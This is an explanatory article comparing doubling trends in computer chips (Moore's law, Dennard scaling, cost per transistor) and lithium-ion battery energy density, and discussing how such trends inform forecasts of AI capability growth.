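# Doubling trends in computer chips and batteries as models for forecasting AI progress

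## How doubling trends are used to forecast AI

A quantity follows a doubling trend when it takes about the same time to double at every stage of its growth. The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip (the tiny switches that carry out its calculations) doubles about every two years. People who forecast artificial intelligence often take a measure of what AI systems can do, or of the computing power that goes into them, that has been doubling at a steady pace, and extend the trend into the future. AI Digest's *A new Moore's Law for AI agents*, an explainer last updated in March 2026, reports that the length of the coding tasks AI agents can complete doubles every seven months.

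Batteries come up less often, mostly as a warning. They have improved for decades too, but much more slowly.

### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at y0 and doubles every D years, its value after t years is

y(t) = y0 · 2^(t/D)

D is the doubling time. After D years the quantity has doubled once; after 3D years it has doubled three times and stands at eight times its starting value. Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives

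log2 y(t) = log2 y0 + t/D

which is the equation of a straight line with slope 1/D. That is why forecasters plot these trends on a logarithmic scale, an axis on which equal distances are equal multiples, so that the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much room as the step from 10 to 100. Steady exponential growth becomes a straight line, faster growth a steeper one, and a lasting change of pace a kink. The scale also flatters the data. A point that looks only slightly off the line can be off by a factor of two.

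The doubling time in years for a yearly growth rate r is ln 2 (about 0.693) divided by ln(1 + r). A quantity that grows 5% a year doubles in about 14 years (0.693/0.0488), and one that grows 41% a year doubles in about two. A quantity that doubles every D months grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) each year, so one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year.

Real trends span this range. American corn yields have risen about 2% a year since 1950, according to *Moore’s Curse*, an IEEE Spectrum column on inflated hopes for technology. Battery energy density, the energy stored per unit of size or weight, improves by 5–8% a year, according to Scientific American's *The Challenge of Replacing Internal Combustion with Batteries That Don’t Combust*. AI time horizons are at the fast end. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, at which it succeeds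 half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, first found that time horizons doubled every seven months, and METR (2026) later put the overall doubling time at 196.5 days. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on that update, gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025 alone.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years | A trend near this pace |
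|---|---|---|---|
| 35 years | 2% | 1.2-fold | US corn yields |
| 14 years | 5% | 1.6-fold | Battery energy density, low estimate |
| 2 years | 41% | 32-fold | Transistors per chip |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | about 145,000-fold | AI time horizon, first estimate |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | about 10 billion-fold | AI time horizon, 2024–2025 models |

The ten-billion-fold entry shows how much the result depends on the doubling time, though it is arithmetic and hardly a forecast. Over two years, a quantity grows 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and 116-fold if it doubles every 3.5 months.

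Writers quote growth rates in two ways that are easy to confuse. *Moore's Curse* gives an 18-month doubling as 46% a year, which is the continuously compounded rate. The same growth is a 59% rise from the start of a year to its end.

### The S-curve

No physical quantity doubles for ever. The usual picture of how growth ends is the S-curve, or sigmoid: growth that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a ceiling. Total cases in an epidemic follow this shape, because the infection eventually runs out of people. In its simplest form,

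y(t) = K / (1 + 2^(−(t − m)/D))

where K is the ceiling, m is the moment when the quantity reaches half of it, and D is the doubling time in the early days. Long before m, the 1 in the denominator hardly counts, and what remains is plain exponential growth.

The percentage by which an S-curve falls below its early exponential trend equals the percentage of the ceiling it has reached. At 3% of the ceiling, the S-curve is 3% below the exponential, a gap too small to notice in noisy data. Suppose the ceiling is 1,000 and the early doubling time is one year. Two years before the S-curve reaches its midpoint, which is half the ceiling, the exponential is at 250 and the S-curve is at 200. A forecaster could easily attribute that gap to measurement error. At the midpoint the true value is half the extrapolation, and two years later it is a fifth.

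The same AI data can support both an exponential and a sigmoid. METR fitted an exponential to its time horizons. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons for 15 leading models and put its midpoint at 6 June 2025, before they wrote the paper. The sigmoid has a much smaller error, but Ge and colleagues measured that error in raw task length, where the few longest horizons dominate, while METR fitted the logarithm of task length. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits are not directly comparable and that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

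Growth can continue after one S-curve levels off. *The real cost of sequencing*, a paper on computing for genomics, treats the chip industry's decades of exponential growth as several S-curves on top of one another, each from a different innovation.

### Wright's law

Moore's law ties progress to the calendar. Wright's law ties it to the amount produced: unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything made so far. It takes its name from Theodore Wright, an aerospace engineer who described the pattern in 1936. As a formula,

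C(x) = C1 · x^(−b)

where C1 is the cost of the first unit, x is cumulative production and b sets the steepness. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the fall per doubling, or learning rate, is 1 − 2^(−b). With b = 0.322 the learning rate is 20%. If the first unit costs $100, the second costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth $51.20 and the 1,024th about $10.74. Each further 20% off takes twice as much production as the one before.

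Solar panels are the standard example. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives them a learning rate of 20%, an average over many published studies. The page also reports that the price fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while capacity doubled almost 21 times. Those figures imply a learning rate closer to 24%, though a footnote calculates 19.3% from them, apparently because of an algebra error. At a 20% learning rate, 21 doublings would have reduced the price only to about a dollar per watt, well over twice the actual 2019 price.

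If cumulative production doubles on a steady schedule, Moore's law and Wright's law make the same forecast. With a 20% learning rate and a doubling of production every two years, cost falls 20% every two years and halves about every six. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found roughly exponential production growth in almost all of the 62 technologies it studied, so past data give little help in choosing between the laws. Their forecasts diverge when production growth slows. If the doubling time lengthens to ten years, cost takes about 31 years to halve under Wright's law, but still about six under Moore's. Extending an AI trend by date likewise assumes that whatever has been driving the trend will keep growing as before.

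### Hardware as a cause and hardware as an analogy

Chips enter AI forecasts in two quite different ways, and arguments about Moore's law often run them together.

One kind of forecast treats better chips as a direct cause of AI progress. Developers train AI systems by running many calculations, so cheaper computing lets them do more training for the same money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years, and training costs rise about 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying the growth in costs by the growth in performance per dollar gives roughly the fivefold total, though the series cover different years. Better chips have therefore contributed to AI progress, but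 bigger budgets account for most of the growth in training computation.

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* is the landmark forecast of this kind. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI with human-level abilities, using the human brain as one of several guides. Cotra then projected how quickly spending, falling chip prices and better algorithms would increase the available computation, and forecast that it would reach the required amount in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says that date now looks about twenty years too late. Because Cotra projected each cause separately, the review could check them one by one, and it finds that the projections were close for spending and chip prices but badly wrong for algorithms.

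The other use treats Moore's law as a precedent. Transistor counts kept doubling for half a century, through obstacles that engineers did not know in advance how to overcome, so AI's doubling trends may continue too. This argument doesn't require chips to drive AI progress, but its strength depends on how closely AI resembles chips. Either argument can fail without the other. If chips stopped improving tomorrow, the causal forecast would lose one of its inputs, while the precedent would become an example of a long trend that eventually ended.

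Batteries, like chips, have a long record of improvement, but they differ in most other ways. This makes them a useful second precedent, because someone who knew only about chips might think steady improvement is always fast and its limits always far away. Scientific American's *Moore's Law and battery technology* relays an explanation of the difference from Fred Schlachter of the American Physical Society. Electrons take up almost no room on a chip, so better manufacturing could keep shrinking the features. In a battery, the ions that carry charge are large, the electrodes and electrolyte also take up space, and chemical reactions fix the voltage. A big gain therefore needs a different chemistry, which will have limits of its own.

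### Two views of a straight line

In the blog post *Straight lines on graphs*, Joel Becker of METR says that AI progress has been remarkably regular. In Becker's experience, people are persuaded of this less by argument than by seeing the trend lines predict progress better than they did. Becker assumes, as a helpful starting point rather than a literal truth, that skills as different as writing and research judgement improve at similar rates from very different levels.

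Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026) proposes that people who do not understand the process behind a trend should, by default, expect it to last about as long again as it already has. Under this rule, a trend that has run for T years has an s/(T + s) chance of ending within the next s years. If AI's current era is counted from 2019, the trend has run for seven years and has a 22% chance of ending within two more. The rule is reasonable, but its result depends on the start date. The count should start at the trend's last change of shape, and the same blog's review of Cotra's report dates a kink in time horizons to around 2024. Counting from then raises the chance to about 50%.

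Others think a trend line is only as reliable as the explanation of what produces it. *Moore's Curse* points out that most of the technologies modern life depends on improve by 1.5 to 3% a year, and that some stop improving. The speed of intercontinental travel rose 5.6% a year from the ocean liners of 1900 to the Boeing 707 of 1958, and has barely changed since. In 1958, the last-as-long-again rule would have given even odds that this growth would continue until 2016.

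This is a good argument against borrowing the rate of Moore's law, so AI's rate of improvement has to be estimated from AI's own record. It is a weaker argument against assuming that the improvement is exponential, because Nagy and colleagues found exponential improvement, though slower, even in fields such as beer production.

The two sides also disagree less than they seem to. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* mocks the sigmoid that Ge and colleagues fitted, because the next model departed from the curve, but agrees that understanding the process behind a trend is better than following any default rule. Ge and colleagues accept that exponential growth could continue if there are new breakthroughs as large as reasoning training, which teaches models to work through a problem in steps. The two sides still disagree about what to assume when nobody understands the process well.

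### Questions to ask of the comparison

A trend's growth rate depends on exactly what the vertical axis measures. The Department of Energy (2022) reports that lithium-ion batteries stored 55 watt-hours per litre in 2008 and 450 in 2020. That is growth of 19% a year, or a doubling about every four years, which is far faster than the 5–8% quoted above for "energy density". Both figures may be correct, because they depend on the type of battery, the years covered, and whether energy is measured per litre or per kilogram. The problem is worse for AI, because time horizons come mainly from coding tasks, where AI companies concentrate their efforts.

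A forecaster also needs to know what drives a trend and whether that cause will last. A smooth fit can hide a change in the cause. The 49% trend in Epoch AI's chip data averages two very different periods. Performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Causes can also differ between technologies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Moore's Law Doesn't Apply to Clean Technologies* attributes the progress of chips to research and redesign, and the falling cost of batteries to larger-scale manufacturing.

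Chemists can largely work out how close batteries are to a limit from the reactions involved. Nobody can do the equivalent calculation for AI, because nobody fully understands why adding computation keeps making models better. The limit for AI may therefore be close or far off.

Progress can also drive further progress. Cheaper solar panels sell more widely, which raises production and lowers the price again, and this loop helps keep the price falling at a steady percentage rate. AI could have a stronger loop because AI systems can do some of the research that improves AI, and a strong enough loop would make the doublings come faster. When Tom Davidson added such a loop to Cotra's model in 2023, the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

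## Moore's law: what doubled and how steadily

Moore's law began as a claim about the cheapest way to build integrated circuits, which combine many electronic components on one piece of silicon and were then a few years old. Gordon Moore, who directed research and development at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, made the claim in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965). Each extra component on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging more thinly, but also adds a chance of a flaw that ruins the whole chip. Past a certain number, the failures cost more than the sharing saves, so at any date there is some number of components at which each one costs least. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965, estimated that it had been doubling every year, and saw no reason for the pace to change much for at least ten years. At that pace, it would reach 65,000 by 1975.

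Moore based the forecast on a line through just five data points from 1959 to 1964, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965* page. The first point was a single transistor, counted as one component, so sixteen yearly doublings give 2^16, or 65,536, components in 1975. The article's own cost estimates implied about 1,000 components for 1970, roughly half the 2,048 that yearly doubling gives. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* (1995), Moore recalled that he had not expected much precision and had mainly wanted to show that the technology had a future.

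### From one year to two

The forecast was close. In 1975 the most complex chip on the market was a 16-kilobit charge-coupled device (CCD) memory, which had about 32,000 components by Moore's count. This was half the number forecast, or fifteen doublings instead of sixteen.

To examine whether the growth could last, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the roughly 65,000-fold gain on the yearly-doubling line into three factors in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*. The area of the largest chips had grown about 20-fold, and finer lines and spacing had raised density about 32-fold. Together these account for a 640-fold gain, leaving a factor of about 100. Moore attributed the rest to "circuit and device cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and on gaps between components. In doublings, larger chips contributed 4.3, finer lines 5 and cleverness 6.6.

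Clever design had contributed the most, but its gains were about to run out. The working parts of a CCD memory already sit side by side, so Moore expected clever design to add at most another factor of four. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer, as before. He therefore forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to about two years by the end of the decade.

Extrapolating the earlier trend would have missed this slowdown. Doubling every year from 1959 to 1995 would have given a chip with 69 billion components. The leading memory chip of 1995 had about 67 million transistors, roughly a thousandth as many.

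Moore got the timing of the slowdown wrong. He knew Intel had larger CCD memories nearly ready for sale, so he moved his predicted slowdown back by about five years. Engineers then discovered that particles from the packaging material could erase stored bits, and CCDs were especially vulnerable. Intel never sold the new ones as memories, and growth slowed at once.

In 1995, Moore thought the plain calculation would have been better. The two size factors alone, 640-fold in sixteen years, imply a doubling every 21 months. Starting from the 1975 chip, that rate gives 106 million components in 1995. Doubling every two years from 1975 gives 34 million, and doubling every year until 1980 and every two years after that gives 190 million. All three estimates are within a factor of three of the actual count, which grew 2,000-fold over the period.

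### Doubling times from real chips

Solving the exponential growth formula for D gives the average doubling time between two chips, T / log2(N2/N1), where T is the number of years between them and N1 and N2 are their component counts. For example, we can compare the single transistor of 1959 with the 64-megabit memory chip that Moore expected to go on sale in 1995. The later chip is a DRAM, the standard kind of computer memory, which uses one transistor per bit, so it has 2^26 transistors, or 67 million. That makes 26 doublings in 36 years, or one every 16.6 months. Splitting the record into shorter periods shows that the count never grew at that pace for long.

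| Period | Chips compared | Doublings | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–1995 | Single transistor to 64-megabit DRAM | 26 | 16.6 months |
| 1959–1975 | Single transistor to 16-kilobit CCD memory | 15 | 12.8 months |
| 1975–1995 | 16-kilobit CCD memory to 64-megabit DRAM | 11 | 21.8 months |
| 1995–2006 | Intel Pentium to Cell processor | 5.5 | 24 months |

The last row uses two processors described by the Computer History Museum. A 1995 Pentium had nearly 5 million transistors, according to the museum's history of Moore's law, and the PlayStation 3's Cell processor had 234 million in 2006, according to its *1974* page.

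These figures depend on how components are counted, when chips are dated and which chips are compared. Moore counted two components for each bit of CCD memory. Counting the capacitor in each DRAM cell as well as the transistor would add a doubling and shorten the 1975–1995 figure to 20 months. Without that extra doubling, the figure would rise to 23 months if the 64-megabit chip slipped to 1996, which Moore thought quite likely. Mixing kinds of chip distorts the figures far more. Memory repeats one small cell millions of times, so in 1995 the leading memory chip had about thirteen times as many transistors as the Pentium. Comparing that memory chip with the Cell processor would show fewer than two doublings in eleven years, which might suggest that Moore's law had stopped holding in the 1990s.

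Progress was uneven within these periods too. Chipmakers advance in generations, or nodes, each a new manufacturing process with smaller features. William Holt, who ran manufacturing at Intel, recounts in the conference paper *Moore's Law* (2016) that new nodes commonly came three years apart in the 1970s and then one to five years apart, until a concerted effort in the 1990s aimed for two. Transistors per unit of area doubled only about every three years before the mid-1990s, and much of the remaining growth in transistors per chip came from making chips larger. Density then doubled about every eighteen months until the early 2000s and roughly every two years afterwards.

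People in the industry could not always tell whether a change of pace would last. The National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002) records a speaker who said memory chips were moving from quadrupling their number of devices every three years to perhaps quadrupling it every two. That shift would have made costs fall by 50% a year instead of 37%, but the speaker doubted the 50% figure.

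### Why smaller transistors were also faster

For decades, shrinking a transistor improved almost everything about it. The transistors in modern processors have a channel of silicon through which current flows, and an electrode called the gate, which a thin insulating layer separates from the channel. When the voltage on the gate passes a threshold, the transistor switches on. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink the whole device without upsetting the way it works. The rule is to divide every length, including the thickness of the insulator, and every voltage by the same factor k. The consequences follow in order:

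- Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the same chip.
- The gate's capacitance C, the charge it needs per volt, falls by a factor of k. Its area is k² times smaller, but the insulator is k times thinner.
- The current I also falls by a factor of k. Switching takes a time proportional to CV/I, where V is the voltage, so each transistor can switch k times faster.
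- The power a transistor draws is proportional to CV²f, where f is how often it switches. With C, V² and f changing by 1/k, 1/k² and k, power falls by a factor of k².

Under Dennard scaling, shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by a factor of k fits k² times as many transistors into the same area. Each draws 1/k² of the power, so the heat from each square millimetre stays the same. With k = 1.4, a typical step from one node to the next, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 1.4 times faster and gets no hotter. Moore anticipated this in 1965, writing that smaller circuits could run faster at the same power per unit of area.

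In practice, chipmakers followed the voltage rule for only about a decade. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues (2005), in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, traced processor voltages from the 1980s onwards. Manufacturers kept the supply at 5 volts until the mid-1990s, partly so that new chips would work with existing systems. They could do this because they were switching to a circuit design that used about a tenth of the power. Voltage then fell in proportion to feature size, at about 10 volts per micrometre, until it reached around 1.3 volts at the 130-nanometre node. Power per unit of area still rose 30-fold, mainly because designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors themselves were improving.

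### Leakage and heat

A transistor below its threshold voltage still leaks some current because heat gives some electrons enough energy to get across. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold is lowered. According to Holt, lowering the threshold by 60 millivolts at room temperature raises leakage tenfold even in an ideal transistor of this type. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) puts the figure at about 100 millivolts for chips at high operating temperature. At that rate, one Dennard step from a threshold of 300 millivolts to 214 multiplies leakage by about seven.

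This thermal relation does not depend on transistor size, so shrinking cannot improve it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that the 1974 paper mentioned the problem. Leakage was so small at the time that engineers could let it multiply for many years, but by the 90-nanometre node of the mid-2000s it had become a significant part of a fast chip's total power. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages any further would have increased total power at a given speed, so supply voltages stopped falling at around 1 volt.

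The insulator under the gate was also a barrier, because it had become so thin that electrons tunnelled through it. In 2006, Dennard and colleagues expected no further thinning unless a new insulating material worked. It did, and chipmakers began adopting it in 2007. Engineers got past this barrier, but the thermal limit on voltage remained.

If voltage stays fixed while transistors shrink by a factor of k, each transistor can still switch k times faster, but its power no longer falls. Because k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, heat per unit of area rises by a factor of k², which is a doubling at each node. Designers responded by restraining clock speeds and putting several processors, or cores, on each chip. Dennard and colleagues calculated that two further nodes with a modest cut in voltage could fit four times as many cores into the same total power, with each core about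 32% faster, compared with twice as fast under the original rule.

The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that transistor counts could not have kept rising for decades without Dennard scaling, because chips would eventually have melted. This argument is persuasive for the 1990s but less so for the years since, when designers have kept adding transistors by running them more slowly and switching off those not in use.

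### What slowed, and when

Moore observed that by 1995 people were using "Moore's law" for almost anything in the chip industry that made a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Whether the law held therefore depends on which trend they meant.

| Quantity | Pace at its best | When it slowed | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Doubling every 13 months, 1959–1975 | 1975, to about two years | Still rising; Intel processors well behind a two-year doubling by 2018 |
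| Clock speed | Doubling with each node in the 1990s | Mid-2000s | 3.8 GHz in 2004, 6.2 GHz in 2024 |
| Single-thread performance | About 50% a year, 1986–2002 | Early 2000s | A few percent a year by 2018 |
| Cost per transistor | Falling 20–30% a year | About 2012, though Intel disagreed | Flat or rising |

Transistor counts have the best record. Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) reports that they have doubled about every two years for more than half a century, "just as Moore predicted". The two-year figure is a fair summary of the long-run average, but "just as Moore predicted" merges two forecasts. Moore's 1965 forecast was for doubling every year, and it was off by a factor of a thousand when extended to 1995. The average also hides that Intel, a leading company, fell behind. By 2018 its processors had about a fifteenth of the transistors that steady two-year doubling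 implied, a lag of nearly eight years.

Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, changed most abruptly. The clock speeds in the table are for Intel's fastest desktop processors, and the later processor reached its top speed only in short bursts. If clock speed had kept doubling every two years from 2004, it would have reached nearly 4,000 GHz by 2024.

Growth in single-thread performance, how quickly a processor gets through one sequence of instructions, slowed more gradually. Designers could still use extra transistors to do more work in each cycle, for instance by having the processor guess which instructions would come next and start on them early. But wrong guesses waste energy, so heat limited this approach too. Adding cores helps only with work that programmers can divide up. If 1% of a program has to run in sequence, 64 cores run it only about 39 times faster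 than one core.

Chip performance is hard to measure consistently, even before any slowdown. *The Future of Microprocessors*, a 2011 article, reports that performance grew 1,000-fold in twenty years, or one doubling every two years. Holt gives a gain of only 3,500-fold between Intel's first microprocessor, from 1971, and one of its processors from the mid-2010s. If both used the same measure, performance would have grown less than fourfold in all the years outside the 2011 article's two decades, so the two figures must be based on different measures.

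Moore's original subject was cost per transistor, which may have stopped falling while transistor counts were still rising. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, estimates that this cost fell 20–30% a year while the trend lasted, halving every two to three years. Holt's figure of a 60,000-fold fall in price per transistor since 1971 fits this range, at about 22% a year.

The evidence that the decline in cost per transistor has ended comes largely from people with a commercial interest in the question. Zvi Or-Bach, who runs a company developing three-dimensional chips, argued in 2014 that the decline had stopped at the 28-nanometre node. Milind Shah of Google presented a supporting analysis in 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, it showed costs rising somewhat since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production at that node in 2012. Holt,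 however, had maintained in 2016 that Intel's costs were still falling at 14 nanometres. Greg Yeric of the processor designer ARM also objected, according to an article from the chip-design software company Cadence, that the graphs of rising cost then in circulation all came from one consultancy's model, because manufacturers keep their real costs secret.

Holt's argument is arithmetically sound. Cost per transistor is the cost of a square millimetre of chip multiplied by the area of a transistor. If a new node makes each square millimetre cost a third more but fits in twice as many transistors, each transistor costs a third less. The saving disappears if density rises by only a third. Intel could therefore have been right about its own 14-nanometre process while customers of other manufacturers saw no improvement. Shah's later analysis makes a general stall in cost reductions around 2012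 more likely than not, though a chip buyer such as Google normally sees prices, which include the manufacturer's profit, rather than costs. The published chapter of *Measuring Moore's Law* also finds that quality-adjusted price declines slowed for memory chips and for custom designs made by outside manufacturers.

### Limits on further shrinking

Engineers have a poor record of predicting which obstacle will stop them. Chipmakers print circuit patterns with light, and its wavelength limits how fine the patterns can be. In 1995 Moore could see no way for conventional optics to print features smaller than 0.18 micrometres, though he admitted that some in the industry had once believed the same about one micrometre. Manufacturers later printed much smaller features by using shorter wavelengths, correcting for distortion and splitting one pattern across several exposures. In 2019 they began mass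 production with extreme ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and needs mirrors instead of lenses.

Cleverness, which Moore thought was nearly exhausted in 1975, has become important again. In the 2010s, the spacing of features shrank by only about 20% every two years, which alone would have raised density by 56%, but density nearly doubled. Part of the difference came from the finFET, a transistor whose channel stands upright like a fin, so that it takes up less of the surface and the gate can control it from three sides. Mollick (2006) lists technical innovation and cleverness as separate sources of density, but the finFET fits both categories because it was a new device that also allowed tighter layouts.

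Chipmakers now face several physical limits at once. TechInsights' *Scaling Turns Into More-Than-Moore* describes devices at the atomic scale, where the gate loses control of the channel and leakage grows. Manufacturers have responded by changing the transistor's shape again, so that the gate completely surrounds the channel in the newest designs. Holt listed this approach in 2016 as a likely successor to the finFET. It reduces leakage but does not remove the thermal limit on voltage. Holt notes that performance suffers badly when conventional transistors run below about half a volt. The wires between transistors also become worse conductors as they shrink. Dennard and colleagues showed that the resistivity of copper rises when a wire is so thin that electrons keep scattering off its surfaces.

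Each new node has also become harder to pay for. Intel paid about $12,000 for a piece of production equipment in 1968, and Moore expected a comparable tool to cost $12 million by the late 1990s, a doubling roughly every three years. He also expected work on the first $3 billion factory to begin by 1998, and suspected that money would eventually limit progress more than technology would. The trade site Abachy now puts the cost of a leading factory at $20 billion to $30 billion. Moore was right to be concerned, but these costs have not yet stopped the industry from developing new nodes.

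Cost trends at the newest nodes have weakened the original reason for putting more transistors on a chip. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, a study by the analyst firm Creative Strategies, covers TSMC's newest processes, A16 and N2, the latter of which entered volume production in late 2025. It concludes that cost per transistor was roughly flat for years and is now rising. The figures are outside estimates, since TSMC does not publish these costs, but they point in the same direction as Shah's analysis. If they are right, chipmakers can still fit more transistors on a chip at the newest nodes, but buyers have to want the extra speed or energy efficiency enough to pay more per transistor.

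## Battery energy density: slower growth toward a chemical limit

For decades, making transistors smaller also made them better. Batteries do not benefit from shrinking in this way because their energy is stored in the material itself, so half the material holds half the energy. Battery makers can raise energy density only by using materials that hold more energy or by reducing the weight and bulk of the other components. Both approaches have worked, but slowly. The best lithium-ion cells have taken roughly 16 years to double the energy they store per kilogram, and chemists can estimate the limit to further improvement.

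### What sets energy density

A lithium-ion cell has two electrodes with an electrolyte, usually a liquid, between them. As the cell discharges, lithium ions move through the electrolyte from the negative electrode to the positive one. Electrons flow in the same direction through an external circuit, where they power a device. The energy delivered is the charge that flows times the voltage. Engineers measure the charge in ampere-hours (Ah), and one ampere-hour at one volt is one watt-hour (Wh).

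The charge a material can hold per gram follows from its chemical formula. The review article *Toward Practical High‐Energy and High‐Power Lithium Battery Anodes* gives the relation as

q = nF / (3.6 M)

where q is the capacity in milliampere-hours per gram, n is the number of electrons each formula unit can exchange, M is the mass of a mole of those units in grams, and F is the charge on a mole of electrons, 96,485 coulombs.

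Lithium iron phosphate (LiFePO4) is the positive electrode material in over half of the world's new electric-vehicle batteries. Each formula unit exchanges one electron and a mole weighs 157.8 grams, so the theoretical capacity is 170 mAh per gram, or 5.9 grams for each ampere-hour. Graphite, the usual negative electrode, holds 372 mAh per gram and adds another 2.7 grams. Together, these 8.6 grams of active material deliver one ampere-hour at about 3.2 volts, which gives this chemistry a theoretical energy density of about 370 Wh/kg.

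No working cell gets near the chemical limit, because a cell also needs metal foils to collect the current, a separator to keep the electrodes apart, electrolyte and a case. These inactive parts can make up half the cell's weight or more, according to *A non-academic perspective on the future of lithium-based batteries* (Frith, Lacey and Ulissi, 2023). In the paper's example, an iron-phosphate cell stores about 160 Wh/kg. Combining hundreds of these cells into a pack adds structure, cooling and electronics, which lowers the figure to about 135 Wh/kg.

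| Stage | Grams per ampere-hour | Wh/kg | Share of theoretical figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active materials alone | 8.6 | 370 | 100% |
| Cell | 20 | 160 | 43% |
| Pack | 23.7 | 135 | 36% |

The same calculation shows why a much better material may improve a battery only slightly. Silicon holds 3,579 mAh per gram, nearly ten times as much as graphite, so replacing graphite with silicon would cut the negative electrode's weight from 2.7 to 0.3 grams per ampere-hour. It would also lower the cell's voltage by about 0.23 volts. If nothing else changed, the iron-phosphate cell's energy density would rise from 160 to 169 Wh/kg, or less than 6%. The gain could be larger in a redesigned cell, because a thinner electrode needs less packaging, or in a cell with a lighter positive electrode. But a better electrode by itself doesn't reduce the weight of the rest of the cell, while Dennard scaling made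 transistors smaller, faster and less power-hungry in a single step.

### The record since lead-acid

*Is There a Moore's Law for Batteries?*, a talk by the battery developer Kaschmitter (2013), is the source for the older figures. Lead-acid batteries date from 1859 and store about 50 Wh/kg. Nickel-cadmium batteries date from 1899 and store about 60 Wh/kg. Nickel-metal hydride batteries went on sale around 1989, and one slide lists them at 60–80 Wh/kg while another lists them at 120. These look like figures for mature products, so the first versions probably stored less. Big Think estimates that a modern Tesla battery stores about six times as much energy per pound as the lead-acid battery of a 1920 electric car.

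Sony began selling lithium-ion cells in 1991, but published figures for the first cells' energy density differ. Frith and colleagues give 120 Wh/kg and 264 Wh/L, while Kaschmitter gives about 100 Wh/kg for 1992. Ziegler and Trancik (2020) compiled the most careful record, in *Re-examining rates of lithium-ion battery technology improvement and cost decline*, from specifications for 1,716 cells. They tracked the 98th percentile in each year so that no single outlier could distort the trend, and their series starts at about 80 Wh/kg and 200 Wh/L.

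The most recent figure in the table below comes from *Cell Energy Density Roadmap to 2035* (Nigel, 2026), published on the engineering site Battery Design and based on 541 dated production cells. The best cell now in production with a negative electrode of graphite and some silicon stores 351 Wh/kg.

| Period | Change | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 to about 2021 | Sixfold, by weight | 1.8% | 39 years | Big Think |
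| 1991–2018 | 80 to 250 Wh/kg | 4.3% | 16 years | Ziegler and Trancik |
| 1991–2018 | 200 to 700 Wh/L | 4.7% | 15 years | Ziegler and Trancik |
| 1991–2023 | 120 to 270 Wh/kg | 2.6% | 27 years | Frith and colleagues |
| 1991–2023 | 264 to 650 Wh/L | 2.9% | 25 years | Frith and colleagues |
| 1992–2011 | 100 to 240 Wh/kg | 4.7% | 15 years | Kaschmitter |
| 2011–2026 | 240 to 351 Wh/kg | 2.6% | 27 years | Kaschmitter, Nigel |

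Much of the spread in the estimates comes from the starting figure. If Sony's first cell stored 120 Wh/kg instead of 80, the growth that Ziegler and Trancik measured would be a third smaller. Frith and colleagues also give 270 Wh/kg as a minimum for mass-produced cells, so their two figures understate the growth somewhat.

Some other published rates are higher and some are lower. All About Industries cites the consultancy McKinsey for a doubling of energy density per cell in 15 years, which is 4.7% a year. *Opening the Door to New Design Rules for Rechargeable Battery Materials* (Soliman and Prieto, 2024) puts the improvement in most measures of battery performance at only 1–2% a year. Every pair in the table gives a rate below 5%, the low end of the commonly quoted range of 5–8%.

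The Department of Energy's series shows much faster growth, but it can't be tracking the best cells. It starts at 55 Wh/L in 2008, and Sony's first cells already held about four times as much energy per litre in 1991. The series presumably tracks whole vehicle packs, which had a lot of wasted space to eliminate.

### Steady growth or spurts

Kaschmitter argued that energy density rises in "unpredictable spurts" as new technologies arrive and then mature. The competing view is that it grows steadily by a few percent a year.

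A constant growth rate fits a century of battery energy density poorly. Extrapolating Ziegler and Trancik's 4.3% annual growth back from 1991 gives about 4 Wh/kg for 1920, but lead-acid car batteries of the time held several times that. Batteries must have improved much more slowly before lithium-ion than after it.

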